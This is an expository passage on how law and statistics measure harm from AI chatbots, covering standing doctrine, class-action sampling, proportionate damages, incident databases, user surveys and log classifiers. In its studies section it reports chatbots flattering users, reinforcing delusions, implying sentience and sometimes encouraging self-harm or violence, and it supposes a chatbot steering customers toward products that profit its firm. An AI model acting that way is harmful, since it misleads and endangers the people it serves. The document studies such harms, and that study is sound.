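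The court held that even unnamed class members need evidence of an injury at summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can reject claims without a trial, but that the evidence can be circumstantial. The trial judge had wrongly demanded direct proof, and now has to decide whether a jury could reasonably infer that the mismatched reports were wrong. In a case about a chatbot, a classifier's labels might be circumstantial evidence like the mismatched numbers. They would suggest who got wrong advice, but not who lost money because of it.

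The Supreme Court may soon return to the question of uninjured class members. In March 2026 it declined to hear another case on the question, over a drug made by Takeda. In Kroger's case it asked the customers to respond, and its online record, *The Kroger Co., dba Fred Meyer, Inc., Petitioner v. Elisha Solano* (2026), gives 4 December 2026 as the deadline. At the end of November the Court had not decided whether to hear the appeal.

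Classes that want only an injunction avoid most of this. Another Greenberg Traurig newsletter reports that in 2026 the D.C. Circuit reaffirmed that such a class needs just one member with standing.

### Thresholds of harm in Europe

European data-protection law is more generous to people with slight injuries. Austria's postal service used an algorithm to guess which political party people were likely to favour. One man, called UI in the court papers, learned that the algorithm had linked him to a party he disliked. He asked for €1,000 for the upset, the loss of trust and the feeling of exposure. The postal service had not shared the guess with anyone, so under *TransUnion* he would have been in much the same position as the 6,332.

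In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with the US majority that a claimant must show both a breach of the law and damage that the breach caused. But it held that the damage can be emotional and does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. National courts decide how much to award, which may be very little. In later cases the same court held that a well-founded fear that someone will misuse leaked data can count as damage, but a purely hypothetical risk cannot.

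UK law looked stricter in *Lloyd v Google* (2021), which concerned an older statute. The Supreme Court held that "damage" meant financial loss or distress, and that losing control of one's data was not enough. Because Lloyd sought the same sum for every iPhone user in the claim, he had to rely on the harm to the least affected user, which the judges considered too trivial for compensation. In a 2025 case about misdirected pension statements, however, the Court of Appeal held that data-protection claims do not have to meet a minimum level of seriousness.

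Other European rules do set thresholds. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". A new EU directive on defective products covers software and drops the old €500 minimum for property damage. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. But it does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help a shopper who lost €4.

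### Three chatbot users

In a hypothetical case, three people use the same assistant. One loses $4 because of wrong advice about a refund. Another uses the faulty model for a year and loses nothing. The third person's political views shift slightly without her noticing.

| User | US federal courts | US state courts | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost $4 | Yes, in a large class action | Yes | Possibly, under national contract or negligence law |
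| Exposed, no loss | No damages; perhaps an injunction | Only if state law allows claims without a loss | Only if personal data were involved and she suffered distress |
| Views shifted | Almost certainly not | Very unlikely | Only if the company misused her data and this upset her |

The shopper has the kind of injury that courts accept most readily. She also has to show that the advice probably caused it. The advice causes two out of three of the losses that follow it, so it probably caused hers. She could not take a $4 claim to federal court alone, because for claims under state law those courts generally require more than $75,000 for one person or more than $5 million for a class. A year of these losses comes to $41.6 million, which would pass the class threshold. On her own she would have to use a state small-claims court, if her contract with the company allows it.

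The user who lost nothing is like the woman who got home safely, but that user might still ask for an injunction if she plans to keep using the assistant. At ten conversations a week, she has about a 10% chance of losing $4 at least once in a year. It is hard to predict whether a judge would call that risk imminent and substantial. The company would also argue that she now knows about the fault and can protect herself. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument against a woman who had bought wipes wrongly labelled "flushable", because she still could not trust the label in future. Other appeals courts have been less sympathetic to such plaintiffs.

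A user who pays for the assistant could argue that she overpaid. In 2026 the Second Circuit let parents sue a baby food company on that basis, as Greenberg Traurig reports. The parents alleged that they had paid for food the company presented as safe, when it contained harmful levels of heavy metals. They did not have to show that it had made their children ill. A subscriber would need to point to a similar promise about the quality of the advice, but most assistants come with a warning that they make mistakes. Someone on a free plan could not argue that they overpaid, because they have paid nothing.

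She could also try state court, where Article III does not apply. Thomas pointed out in his dissent that *TransUnion* might therefore be a "pyrrhic victory" for the company. Defendants can usually move a large class action from state to federal court, but if the federal judge finds that the plaintiffs lack standing, the case normally goes back to state court.

But states differ in what they require. Texas courts demand a concrete injury, much as federal courts do. California's main unfair competition law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, though the state's highest court has accepted an "identifiable trifle" there too. That rule would cover the shopper but not the user who lost nothing. She would need a law more like the Illinois biometric law, which allows claims without any harm beyond the violation itself.

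The user whose views shifted has the weakest case almost everywhere. She has lost no money, and a slight change of opinion does not resemble any harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. If the company had unlawfully used her personal data to work out how to persuade her, she could bring a claim like UI's in Europe. But UI was upset because he had found out what the postal service had done, and she has not noticed anything. Nor could she sue in US federal court over a narrowing of opinion across the whole population, because standing there requires an injury particular to her.

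## Proving harm to a group by statistics

Shoppers who have standing still have to prove their claims. In the running example, wrong refund advice causes more than 10 million losses a year, and no court could hear that many people testify about what the assistant told them and what they would otherwise have done. Their lawyers would need representative evidence, which uses a sample to prove facts about a whole group. US courts sometimes accept such evidence, and two Supreme Court decisions about pay largely explain when.

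### Wal-Mart's managers and Tyson's pork plant

The women in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011) wanted back pay for a class of about 1.5 million. An appeals court had suggested that a court-appointed official examine a sample of the women and decide which of them had suffered discrimination and how much pay they had lost. The court would then assume that the rest of the class had the same share of valid claims and the same average loss. If 40% of the sampled claims were valid and worth $5,000 on average, Wal-Mart would owe $3 billion (1.5 million × 0.4 × $5,000). The appeals court had approved this method once before, in a case against the estate of the Philippine dictator Ferdinand Marcos, where damages for 9,541 people were based on 137 randomly chosen claims.

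Justice Scalia called the plan "Trial by Formula", and all nine justices rejected it. Under US discrimination law, an employer owes a woman no back pay if it can show a lawful reason for the way it treated her. The Rules Enabling Act forbids courts to use procedural rules, including the class action rule, to take away such a defense. Wal-Mart therefore had the right to defend itself against each woman's claim.

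In *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court accepted a sample as evidence. Workers at a pork plant in Storm Lake, Iowa, said Tyson did not pay them for all the time they spent putting on and taking off required protective gear. Federal law requires overtime pay only beyond 40 hours a week, so each worker had to show that the unpaid minutes took them past 40. Tyson had never recorded those minutes.

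The workers' lawyers hired an industrial relations expert, Kenneth Mericle, who made 744 video observations of workers changing. He estimated that changing took an average of 18 minutes a day in two departments and 21.25 minutes in the department that slaughtered the hogs. A second expert, Liesl Fox, added these averages to each worker's own time records. For someone in the slaughter department with 39.125 recorded hours over six days, changing adds 2.125 hours. Tyson had already paid for one hour of that, so the total is 40.25 hours and Tyson owes a quarter of an hour of overtime. Tyson owes nothing to someone with 38 recorded hours, because the same calculation gives a total of 39.125.

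Fox found that 212 of the 3,344 workers had no overtime and therefore no claim. She estimated the others' unpaid wages at about $6.7 million. The jury awarded $2.9 million.

The Supreme Court upheld the verdict by six votes to two. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that lawyers can justify a sample by showing that each class member could have relied on it in an individual lawsuit. A Tyson worker suing alone would have needed Mericle's study too, because Tyson had no records. The worker could have used it because the Court had held in 1946 that workers may rely on reasonable estimates when an employer fails to keep required records. The Tyson workers also did similar jobs in one plant under one pay policy. A Wal-Mart employee suing alone, by contrast, could not have won with evidence of how a manager at another store had treated someone else.

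Justice Thomas, dissenting, pointed out that the workers' times varied widely. In two of the departments, putting on gear at the lockers took one person 35 seconds and another more than 10 minutes. If Mericle's averages were even slightly too high, another 282 workers would have had no claim.

The size of the verdict suggests that the jury thought the averages were too high. But the jury gave only a total, so nobody could tell which workers it believed had worked more than 40 hours. Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with the majority about the sample but doubted that the trial judge could divide the money without paying uninjured people. Tyson had helped create this problem by opposing separate proceedings on liability and damages. In a chatbot case, a judge could reduce the problem by asking the jury for separate findings on the harmful-output rate, the counterfactual effect and the average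 loss, instead of one sum.

Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. Trask, in *Litigation Matters*, calls it "easily limited to its facts", because labour law already allowed this kind of estimate and Tyson's choices in court had helped to keep the evidence in the case. Gelbach (2017), in *The Triangle of Law and the Role of Evidence in Class Action*, reports that Tyson had hired an expert to make a competing study but never called him to testify, and that it did not object when the workers introduced theirs. Gelbach, who had signed a brief on the workers' side, thinks it mattered little that the evidence was statistical. He thinks it mattered more that the workers had to prove something nobody could observe directly any more, so any evidence would have rested on assumptions.

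### Using a sample in the refund case

Suppose a classifier finds wrong refund advice in one conversation in 1,000. A shopper who offered only that finding would show a 0.1% chance that the assistant misled her. She would lose an individual suit on that evidence, so a class could not rely on it either. The record of her own chat would be better evidence, if the company still has it. The class's lawyers could run the classifier on every member's chats, but that would be searching individual records rather than sampling.

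A sample is more useful for showing what people would have done with correct advice, which no company could record. If a randomised trial found that 30% of people lost money after wrong advice and 10% after correct advice, both a single shopper and the class could reasonably rely on it.

The company would answer that its users have less in common than the Tyson workers did. They ask about different shops and different amounts of money, and some would have checked the advice. The users' lawyers could meet part of this objection by defining the class narrowly, such as everyone the assistant wrongly told that one large retailer must accept late returns. They would then need an experiment that tested that advice on similar people.

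### Why the risk has to double

The refund figures favor the shoppers because wrong advice triples the risk of losing money. Many harmful things raise a risk by much less. Suppose a factory leaks a chemical into a town's water, and 120 people develop a cancer that only 100 would have developed without the leak, so the leak caused 20 of the cases. If doctors cannot tell those 20 from the rest, the chance that the leak caused any one patient's cancer is 20 in 120, or 1 in 6.

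In an ordinary civil case, a plaintiff must show that the claim is more than 50% likely to be true. None of the 120 patients can do this, so the factory pays nothing, even though it made 20 people ill.

The same calculation works for any numbers. If B is the number of cases expected without the exposure and E is the number with it, the chance that the exposure caused a given case is:

(E − B) / E = 1 − B/E

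This is more than one half only if E is more than twice B, meaning that the exposure more than doubles the risk. In 1995, for example, the Ninth Circuit rejected claims that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects, partly because the plaintiffs' experts did not say that the drug more than doubled the risk.

The formula assumes that the leak only added cases. If it also caused some people to develop cancer years earlier than they otherwise would have, it harmed more than 20 of the patients. The odds also vary by patient, and might exceed 50% for someone who drank from the worst well and had no other risk factors.

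Above the threshold, the rule makes companies pay for more harm than they caused. In the refund case, 300,000 people a week lose money after wrong advice, and each can say the advice probably caused the loss. If they all won, the company would pay $1.2 million a week for $800,000 of harm.

The result also depends heavily on what a careful assistant would have done instead. The shoppers' lawyers would say it would have given correct advice. The company might reply that it would have admitted it did not know, and that the shoppers would then have searched the web, where 250,000 of the 300,000 would have lost money anyway. The chance that the assistant caused a given shopper's loss then drops to 1 in 6, the same as for the cancer patients, and the company owes nothing.

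### Paying everyone a share

In *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases* (1984), the law professor David Rosenberg proposed solving this problem by having courts award damages in proportion to the probability of causation. If each cancer costs the patient $600,000, each of the 120 patients would receive a sixth of that, or $100,000. The factory would pay $12 million, the cost of the 20 cancers it caused, which would give it the right incentive to prevent another leak.

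Without a statute, courts have mostly refused to split damages among everyone who became ill. The 20 people the leak made ill would get only a sixth of their loss, while 100 people would get $100,000 each for an illness the factory did not cause. That is hard to reconcile with the traditional idea that damages repair a wrong one party did to another. Since *TransUnion*, federal courts also cannot award damages to class members who suffered no injury from the defendant's conduct, a point Chief Justice Roberts had already raised in *Tyson*.

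A town with 100 expected cancers will have 120 or more about 3% of the time by chance. With thousands of towns and chemicals to choose from, lawyers would find plenty of small increases that were due to chance. A court that dropped the doubling rule would therefore need to be stricter about the quality of the studies.

Courts in several US states make an exception when a doctor's negligence reduces a patient's chance of survival. The patient can recover part of the full damages, even if the patient would probably have died anyway.

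### A chatbot that steers its customers

A hypothetical case in the legal literature on AI applies Rosenberg's idea to a brokerage whose chatbot recommends investments. The firm has a legal duty to act in its customers' interests, but it earns more on some products than on others. Market surveys and experts show that a fair chatbot would have recommended the products that earn the firm more to 4,000 customers. This one recommended them to 5,000, so it wrongly steered 1,000 people to those products.

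Each of the 5,000 customers has a 1 in 5 chance of being someone the chatbot steered, so each would lose an individual lawsuit. Suppose the wrong product costs a customer $500. Proportionate damages would give each customer 20% of that, or $100, and the firm would pay $500,000 in total, which equals the harm it did. If the law gave all 5,000 a full award, the firm would pay $2.5 million, five times the harm.

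| Case | Expected anyway | Actual cases | Chance of causation | Cases paid for if "more likely than not" | Cases paid for in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical leak | 100 | 120 | 1 in 6 | 0 | 20 |
| Brokerage chatbot | 4,000 | 5,000 | 1 in 5 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Refunds, compared with correct advice | 100,000 | 300,000 | 2 in 3 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Refunds, compared with a web search | 250,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 6 | 0 | 50,000 |

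The last column shows the total, in full awards, paid for the cancers, so 120 payments of one sixth of an award appear as 20. This total always equals the number of cancers the defendant caused.

The customers could avoid all this if a computer could show what a fair chatbot would have told them. That kind of comparison can work for some kinds of AI. Suppose a badly designed program misses early cancers on medical scans. An expert can run each patient's scan through a better program and see whether it finds the cancer. The results may be definite enough to identify the patients whose cancer the bad program should have found.

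Chatbots are harder to test because their answers are partly random. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software normally picks among the likely ones by chance. Journalists at The Markup saw this when they tested New York City's official chatbot. It correctly told one reporter that landlords had to accept housing vouchers, but when ten Markup staff members asked the same question, it told all of them that landlords did not have to.

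Suppose the brokerage has 10,000 similar customers. A fair chatbot would recommend the more expensive product to any of them in 40% of conversations, and the firm's chatbot does so in 50%. An expert could take one customer who was recommended that product, rerun her conversation 1,000 times on each chatbot, and measure both rates precisely. But the expert would learn only that there is a 1 in 5 chance she was steered, which the sales figures already showed.

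Choosing the fair chatbot is also difficult, because two programs can both be fair on average and still give different results for a particular customer. The firm and its customers would each pick the program that helped their side.

### Wrongs to some members, and wrongs only to the group

The brokerage committed a probabilistic wrong. It steered 1,000 real people, and someone with perfect information could name them, but statistics cannot show which customers they were. Each of the 5,000 customers has a 1 in 5 chance of having been steered, and these chances add up to the correct total of 1,000.

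With an aggregate wrong, even perfect information would not produce a list of victims, because the wrong exists only when conduct towards many people is taken together. In another hypothetical from the same literature, the members of a guild of minor authors have each written one book that sold poorly, and a company has unlawfully trained a language model on all their books. The members claim unjust enrichment, which would entitle them to the profit the company made from using their work. Leaving out any one book would not have changed the model's quality or earnings, so the profit from each book is zero, but if the company had left out all the books, the model would not have been good enough to sell.

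Proportionate damages do not help the authors. Each author's share of the profit, measured book by book, is zero, so the total is also zero. A court would have to recognize a group claim that no member has individually, which US class action law does not generally allow. Judges have some freedom with unjust enrichment because its remedies have traditionally been flexible, but otherwise a legislature would probably have to create the claim.

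A town council that receives 10,000 letters making the same few arguments has a similar problem, because removing any one letter would change nothing.

### Laws that let courts assess the total

The US Congress has already allowed sampling as proof of one kind of small loss. A state can sue on behalf of its residents when companies fix prices. The U.S. Code's *Measurement of damages* (2024) lets the state prove damages "in the aggregate by statistical or sampling methods" once a court has determined that the defendant agreed to fix prices. The state can also calculate the total overcharge or use another reasonable method that the court permits. It does not have to prove any resident's individual claim.

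If a cartel added 10 cents to each carton of milk and a state's residents bought 50 million cartons, the state could claim $5 million in overcharges without finding any receipts. But the state must first prove that the companies fixed prices, and it cannot use the statute's sampling provision to do so.

UK competition law has a similar provision, which lets a specialist tribunal award damages to a whole class without assessing what each member lost. Its main test was *Merricks v Mastercard*. In 2017 the tribunal refused to let Walter Merricks's claim over card fees go ahead, partly because it saw no practical way to pay people according to their own losses. The UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that this was a mistake. The tribunal then reconsidered, and the case became the first opt-out claim of its kind to be certified, according to The Global Legal Post's *Merricks prepares to distribute £100m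 to consumers after settling dispute*.

The parties settled before any award, so the tribunal never had to calculate the total, but it did have to decide who should get the £200 million. Expert evidence suggested that very few of the 44 million class members would claim if each could get only £4.50 (Monckton Chambers, 2026), so the tribunal reserved at least £100 million for those who do. Sky News' *Millions of consumers could get £70 each after Mastercard lawsuit* (2026) reports that about 2.2 million people, or 5% of the class, are expected to claim and receive £45 each. If fewer claim, each can get at most £70, and the rest goes to a charity. The litigation funder accepted £62.6 million plus interest, according to Legal Futures' *Merricks and funder settle with consumers set for Mastercard money*.

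These payments barely depend on what each person lost. Someone who spent heavily in shops that accepted Mastercard gets the same £45 as someone who made one small purchase. Rosenberg's scheme is at least as careful, because it ties each payment to the chance that the defendant caused the loss.

### Whether this is fair to the company

Companies object that they lose the chance to contest each claim. Gelbach reports that Tyson based this argument at the Supreme Court on the Rules Enabling Act and the constitutional right to due process, which includes a fair chance to defend oneself.

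The Rules Enabling Act stops courts from changing people's rights through procedure, but Congress can change those rights itself, as it did for price fixing. Due process is a more serious obstacle because Congress cannot repeal it. Merricks's case cannot settle the due process question, since the UK has no equivalent clause that lets judges strike down an Act of Parliament.

But a company's main financial interest is the total it pays, and a good sample protects that. Under the plan in *Dukes*, Wal-Mart could have been allowed to present its defence in every sampled case. If it had justified its treatment of 60% of the sampled women, it would have paid nothing for about 60% of the class. Some random error would remain, but it is as likely to favour the company as the class. With 137 sampled claims, half of them valid, the 95% range for the share of valid claims in the whole class is about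 42% to 58%. With 1,000 sampled claims, it narrows to about 47% to 53%.

The company can also challenge the sample. That defence applies to every class member at once, and it might have worked for Tyson if Tyson had used its own expert's study. It would be strong against lawyers who measured harm only among users who had complained.

The objection is stronger when the sample has to prove that the company did anything wrong. The US price-fixing statute avoids this problem by requiring a finding against the defendant first, and Merricks relied on an earlier European Commission decision that Mastercard's fees broke competition law. Price fixing also tends to raise the price for nearly every buyer, so the main dispute is about the amount. Wrong refund advice loses money for only one in five of the people who receive it, and these laws offer less support for using a sample to decide whether someone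 lost anything.

Under the UK's approach, Mastercard could still argue that its fees had raised prices less than Merricks said, or not at all. By the time the tribunal approved the settlement, it thought Merricks had little chance of winning much more than £200 million.

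## What users report: complaints, incident databases and surveys

Measuring how much harm a real assistant does can start with the people who say it harmed them. Some complain to an agency, join a support group or talk to a journalist, while others mention the harm only when they answer a survey.

### Reports that people volunteer

The AI Incident Database is a public website that collects news stories and submissions about harm from AI and gives each case a number, which had reached 1783 by late November 2026. Its *ChatGPT users* page and related lists include several suicides, but also smaller harms. ChatGPT reportedly gave a couple in Japan the wrong hours for a ropeway, which left them stranded after a hike. Several chatbots gave wrong guidance on ISAs, the UK's tax-free savings accounts. A 60-year-old man ended up in hospital with bromide poisoning after ChatGPT reportedly suggested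 sodium bromide as a substitute for chloride, which is part of table salt.

A single report can give testers a new question to add to their tests. Few people testing a chatbot's medical advice would have thought to ask about bromide before the bromide case was reported.

Complaints to government agencies can help in the same way. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* describes 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the FTC received in the year to mid-2025. One person followed its instructions for feeding a puppy, and the dog got sick. Another burned their skin after taking its advice on cleaning a washing machine. A mother in Utah wrote that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication.

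Soon afterwards, FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* counted about 200 complaints against AI companies in the FTC's database. Some were about poor service. One customer had bought Claude's $100 plan and kept running into limits, much like the plaintiffs in *Kahn*. Nobody had verified the complaints, and some people had confused crypto services with the AI company xAI. The FTC doesn't respond to individual complaints but uses them to decide what to investigate.

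Doctors publish case reports for similar reasons. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensely while writing his master's thesis. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania and came to believe that he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from US tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He recovered after a hospital stay and had a full-time job seven months later.

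Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The case alone is weak evidence, because mania often first appears in a person's twenties, and intense chatbot use could be an early symptom of mania or a cause of it. But it gives other psychiatrists a reason to ask their patients about chatbots.

### Why the reports give no rate

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of reports combines how many people use an assistant, how often it harms them and how many of those harmed report it.

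In the running example, wrong refund advice causes 10.4 million losses a year. If one loss in 100,000 led to a complaint, an agency would receive 104 complaints, close to the number the FTC received about ChatGPT. The same 104 complaints would mean only 1,040 losses if one loss in ten led to a complaint. An agency can't tell from the complaints alone which rate is closer to the truth.

People probably report only a tiny share of the harm. Reiter notes in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that most people have never heard of the incident databases. The UK and many other countries require reports of harm from medicines but not from chatbots. The EU and California require some AI companies to report incidents, but only serious or catastrophic ones, so a $4 loss would not count.

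News coverage introduces further biases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, warns that databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event to report. The biases also change over time, so a count can rise or fall even when the amount of harm has not changed. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public interest in AI increases reports, but journalists may cover individual errors less as AI becomes routine.

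A single entry in an incident database can also cover more than one victim. The OECD's incident monitor records a study of 19 users as one incident (*Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions*, 2026). Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When they used a language model to count the cases within each entry, the total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of these cases came from two entries, one of which was about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

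Mengesha and colleagues separately estimated that US users had about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, by applying OpenAI's published figures to all chatbots. Over the same period, the number of conversations in which people sought support over suicide or self-harm tripled from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that chatbots handled badly fell from 60% to 33%. The estimate is rough because other companies' chatbots may behave differently from OpenAI's. It also counts bad replies, most of which probably did not lead to self-harm.

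### Studies of people who say they were harmed

The 19 users in the OECD entry come from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations from people who say a chatbot harmed them psychologically. The researchers advertised on social media, through public announcements and by word of mouth, and asked people to upload their chats. Other chats came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally, and journalists referred some people whose stories they had investigated. The researchers excluded chats that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no sign of delusions, which left 391,562 messages.

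The team read samples of the chats and drew up 28 codes, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts" and "chatbot claims to be sentient". One of Google's Gemini models then labelled every message. In a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Two researchers also read every message the model flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, although the researchers used a broad definition that included restating what the user had just said. In 21.2% of their messages, the chatbots implied that they were sentient. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long on average.

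Users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or helped with self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in either 17% or 33% of cases; the paper gives both figures.

These percentages describe people whose chatbot use had already gone badly wrong. All 19 showed signs of delusions because the researchers excluded anyone who did not. The study also had no comparison group. If chatbots are just as sycophantic towards everyone, sycophancy alone can't explain why these 19 people became deluded when most users don't. 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, so newer models may behave differently. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such experiences may be rare.

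*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) studied 185 accounts that people had sent to the Human Line Project. Clinicians saw clear signs of delusions in 102 of them (55%). About 17% mentioned a lost job, and four described a suicide.

Users wrote 95 of the accounts, and relatives, partners and others wrote 90. The second group mentioned social isolation more often by 54 percentage points, and loss of insight (not realising that one is ill) by 38 points. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in the middle of a delusion may not recognise it, and that families may write in about the worst cases. They call their findings "preliminary signal detection" and warn against using them to estimate prevalence. Both studies recruited through the same support group, so adding their cases together could count some people twice.

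Health records avoid some of this self-selection. Reiter describes a study by Olsen and colleagues, who searched psychiatric notes covering 1.5 million people in Denmark and found 38 cases in which chatbot use had done harm, fewer than 0.1% of the service's patients. Unlike a support group, a health service knows how many patients it has. But the study misses anyone whose doctor did not ask about chatbots, and psychiatric patients are not typical users.

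### How drug regulators find a signal

Drug regulators face a similar problem. Doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, but most side effects go unreported, and the regulators often don't know exactly how many people took a drug. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses this kind of system, called adverse event reporting, as a model for AI.

Regulators don't try to get a rate from these reports. Instead, they look for drugs with an unusually large share of reports about one side effect. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio. Suppose an agency has received 1,000 complaints about chatbots:

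| | Reports of delusions | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | a = 60 | b = 240 |
| All other chatbots | c = 40 | d = 660 |

The reporting odds ratio compares the odds that a report about chatbot A concerns delusions with the same odds for the other chatbots:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (60 / 240) / (40 / 660) ≈ 4.1

A ratio of 1 would mean that delusions make up the same share of reports for chatbot A as for the rest. To allow for chance, analysts calculate a 95% range by dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)). Here the range is 2.7 to 6.3. A common rule is to investigate if there are at least three reports and the bottom of the range is above 1, so chatbot A would be investigated.

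The calculation doesn't need the number of users. If chatbot A had ten times as many users, a and b would both be ten times as large and the ratio would stay the same. The ratio would also stay the same if its users were more inclined to complain about everything.

The ratio becomes misleading when something changes the number of one kind of report more than another. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about chatbot A and delusions, and 60 more people report similar experiences. The ratio doubles to 8.3, although the chatbot is no more dangerous than before. Drug researchers call this notoriety bias. The opposite error, called masking, could happen if chatbot A overcharged its subscribers and 720 of them complained. The ratio would drop to about 1.0, hiding the signal.

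Users may also differ between chatbots. A companion app probably attracts more lonely people than a coding assistant does, so it could have a high ratio even if its replies were no worse. And the method can't detect a harm that all chatbots cause equally often. If every assistant gives the same wrong refund advice, each will have a ratio of about 1, however much money people lose. Comparing chatbots with another product, such as search engines, might reveal the problem, but only if people reported it.

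Chatbots also change more than drugs do. In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory of past chats and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. Those changes may have caused some of the harm, but the number of users was also growing. An agency that recorded the model version and date with each complaint could compare versions of one product. Their users would be more similar than the users of two different products.

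### Asking a random sample

A survey can give a rate because the researcher knows how many people answered. Meta's internal survey of Instagram users is a good model. In 2021 the company asked more than 200,000 users about specific bad experiences in the previous seven days. Among users aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances. The results became public through Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, and through lawsuits by US states. Meta's published safety figures looked much better because they mostly measured how often people saw posts that broke its rules.

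The seven-day window makes events easier to remember and gives a weekly rate that researchers can compare over time. Surveys of chatbot users have so far asked vaguer questions. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 22% of American users of language models said they had felt manipulated, and 39% said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers. These figures are worrying, but someone can feel manipulated without losing anything.

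In a UK survey by the price comparison service Uswitch, 23% of AI users said that wrong chatbot advice had caused them a real problem (Advanced Television, *Research*, 2026). Of these problems, 25% involved financial losses and 24% involved health scares. If those percentages refer to the people who reported a problem, about 6% of the AI users surveyed reported losing money this way.

The 23% does not refer to a fixed recent period, so we cannot calculate a weekly rate from it. Uswitch also wants press coverage, which gives it a reason to ask questions that produce striking answers. Still, if the true figure is even a tenth of 23%, far more people have had trouble with chatbot advice than the few hundred complaints to the FTC suggest.

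Surveys are less useful for rare harms. In the running example, 200,000 of a billion users lose money each week, or 0.02%. A survey of 1,000 people would include 0.2 of them on average. A survey as large as Meta's would include about 40, but if 1% of people misread the question and wrongly said yes, it would also record about 2,000 false cases, and a larger sample would not improve that ratio.

Asking about the past year would raise the true figure to about 1%, if nobody lost money twice. But people would then have to remember a $4 loss from months ago. A better solution is to ask anyone who says yes what the assistant told them, what they did and how much they lost, and then remove answers that make no sense.

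### Losses that nobody notices

People can report a harm only if they notice it and connect it to the assistant. A burn is easy to notice, but a shopper who wrongly believes she can't return a coat may never learn of her mistake. Small harms from private advice are often hard to notice in this way.

Asking people whether they are satisfied does not solve this, since users rated potentially disempowering chats with Claude above average. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026, Pew Research Center) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health information find it helpful, but we cannot tell from this how much of the information was correct.

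If one in ten of the shoppers in the running example notices the error, a perfect survey would find 20,000 losses a week instead of 200,000. Multiplying by ten would correct this, but the survey can't show that ten is the right number. The survey would also count some losses the assistant didn't cause, because another 100,000 people a week lose money after wrong advice but would have lost it anyway, and some of them will blame the assistant.

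Unnoticed losses can distort estimates of severity too. Suppose half the losses are $1 and half are $7, for an average of $4. If people notice 10% of the small losses and 50% of the large ones, the average loss they report will be $6. An estimate of s based on these reports would be 50% too high, even if every report were accurate.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by asking a random sample of users to share recent conversations and having experts check the advice. The count would then not depend on users spotting errors, though people with the most sensitive conversations would probably be the least willing to share them.

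## Counting harmful outputs in real conversation logs

An AI company can search its own records for harmful replies, so it doesn't need users to notice them. Companies have too many conversations for people to read, so they use classifiers to label them. The share of conversations that a classifier flags gives a first estimate of p, the harmful-output rate. This estimate can be badly wrong, because even a classifier that rarely makes mistakes will wrongly flag many ordinary chats when it labels millions of them.

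### How Clio studies chats that nobody reads

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns in conversations with Claude without having staff read them (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted help with, leaving out private details. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar answers into clusters. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few conversations or accounts. For each remaining cluster, a model writes a title and a short summary, again without private details. Another check removes clusters whose summaries still reveal something private. Analysts see only the remaining summaries and the number of conversations behind each.

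In a test on 19,476 invented chats, Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is accurate enough to show what people mostly use Claude for, but not to count a harm that occurs in one chat in 1,000, because the errors would outnumber the harmful chats by 60 to one.

The results also depend on how researchers word the question. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a criticism of every conversation, Claude will find something to criticise even where it behaved well, and recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable". Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says such mistakes are hard to catch in Anthropic Insights, the new name for Clio, because no one can read the conversations.

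### What 1.5 million Claude conversations showed

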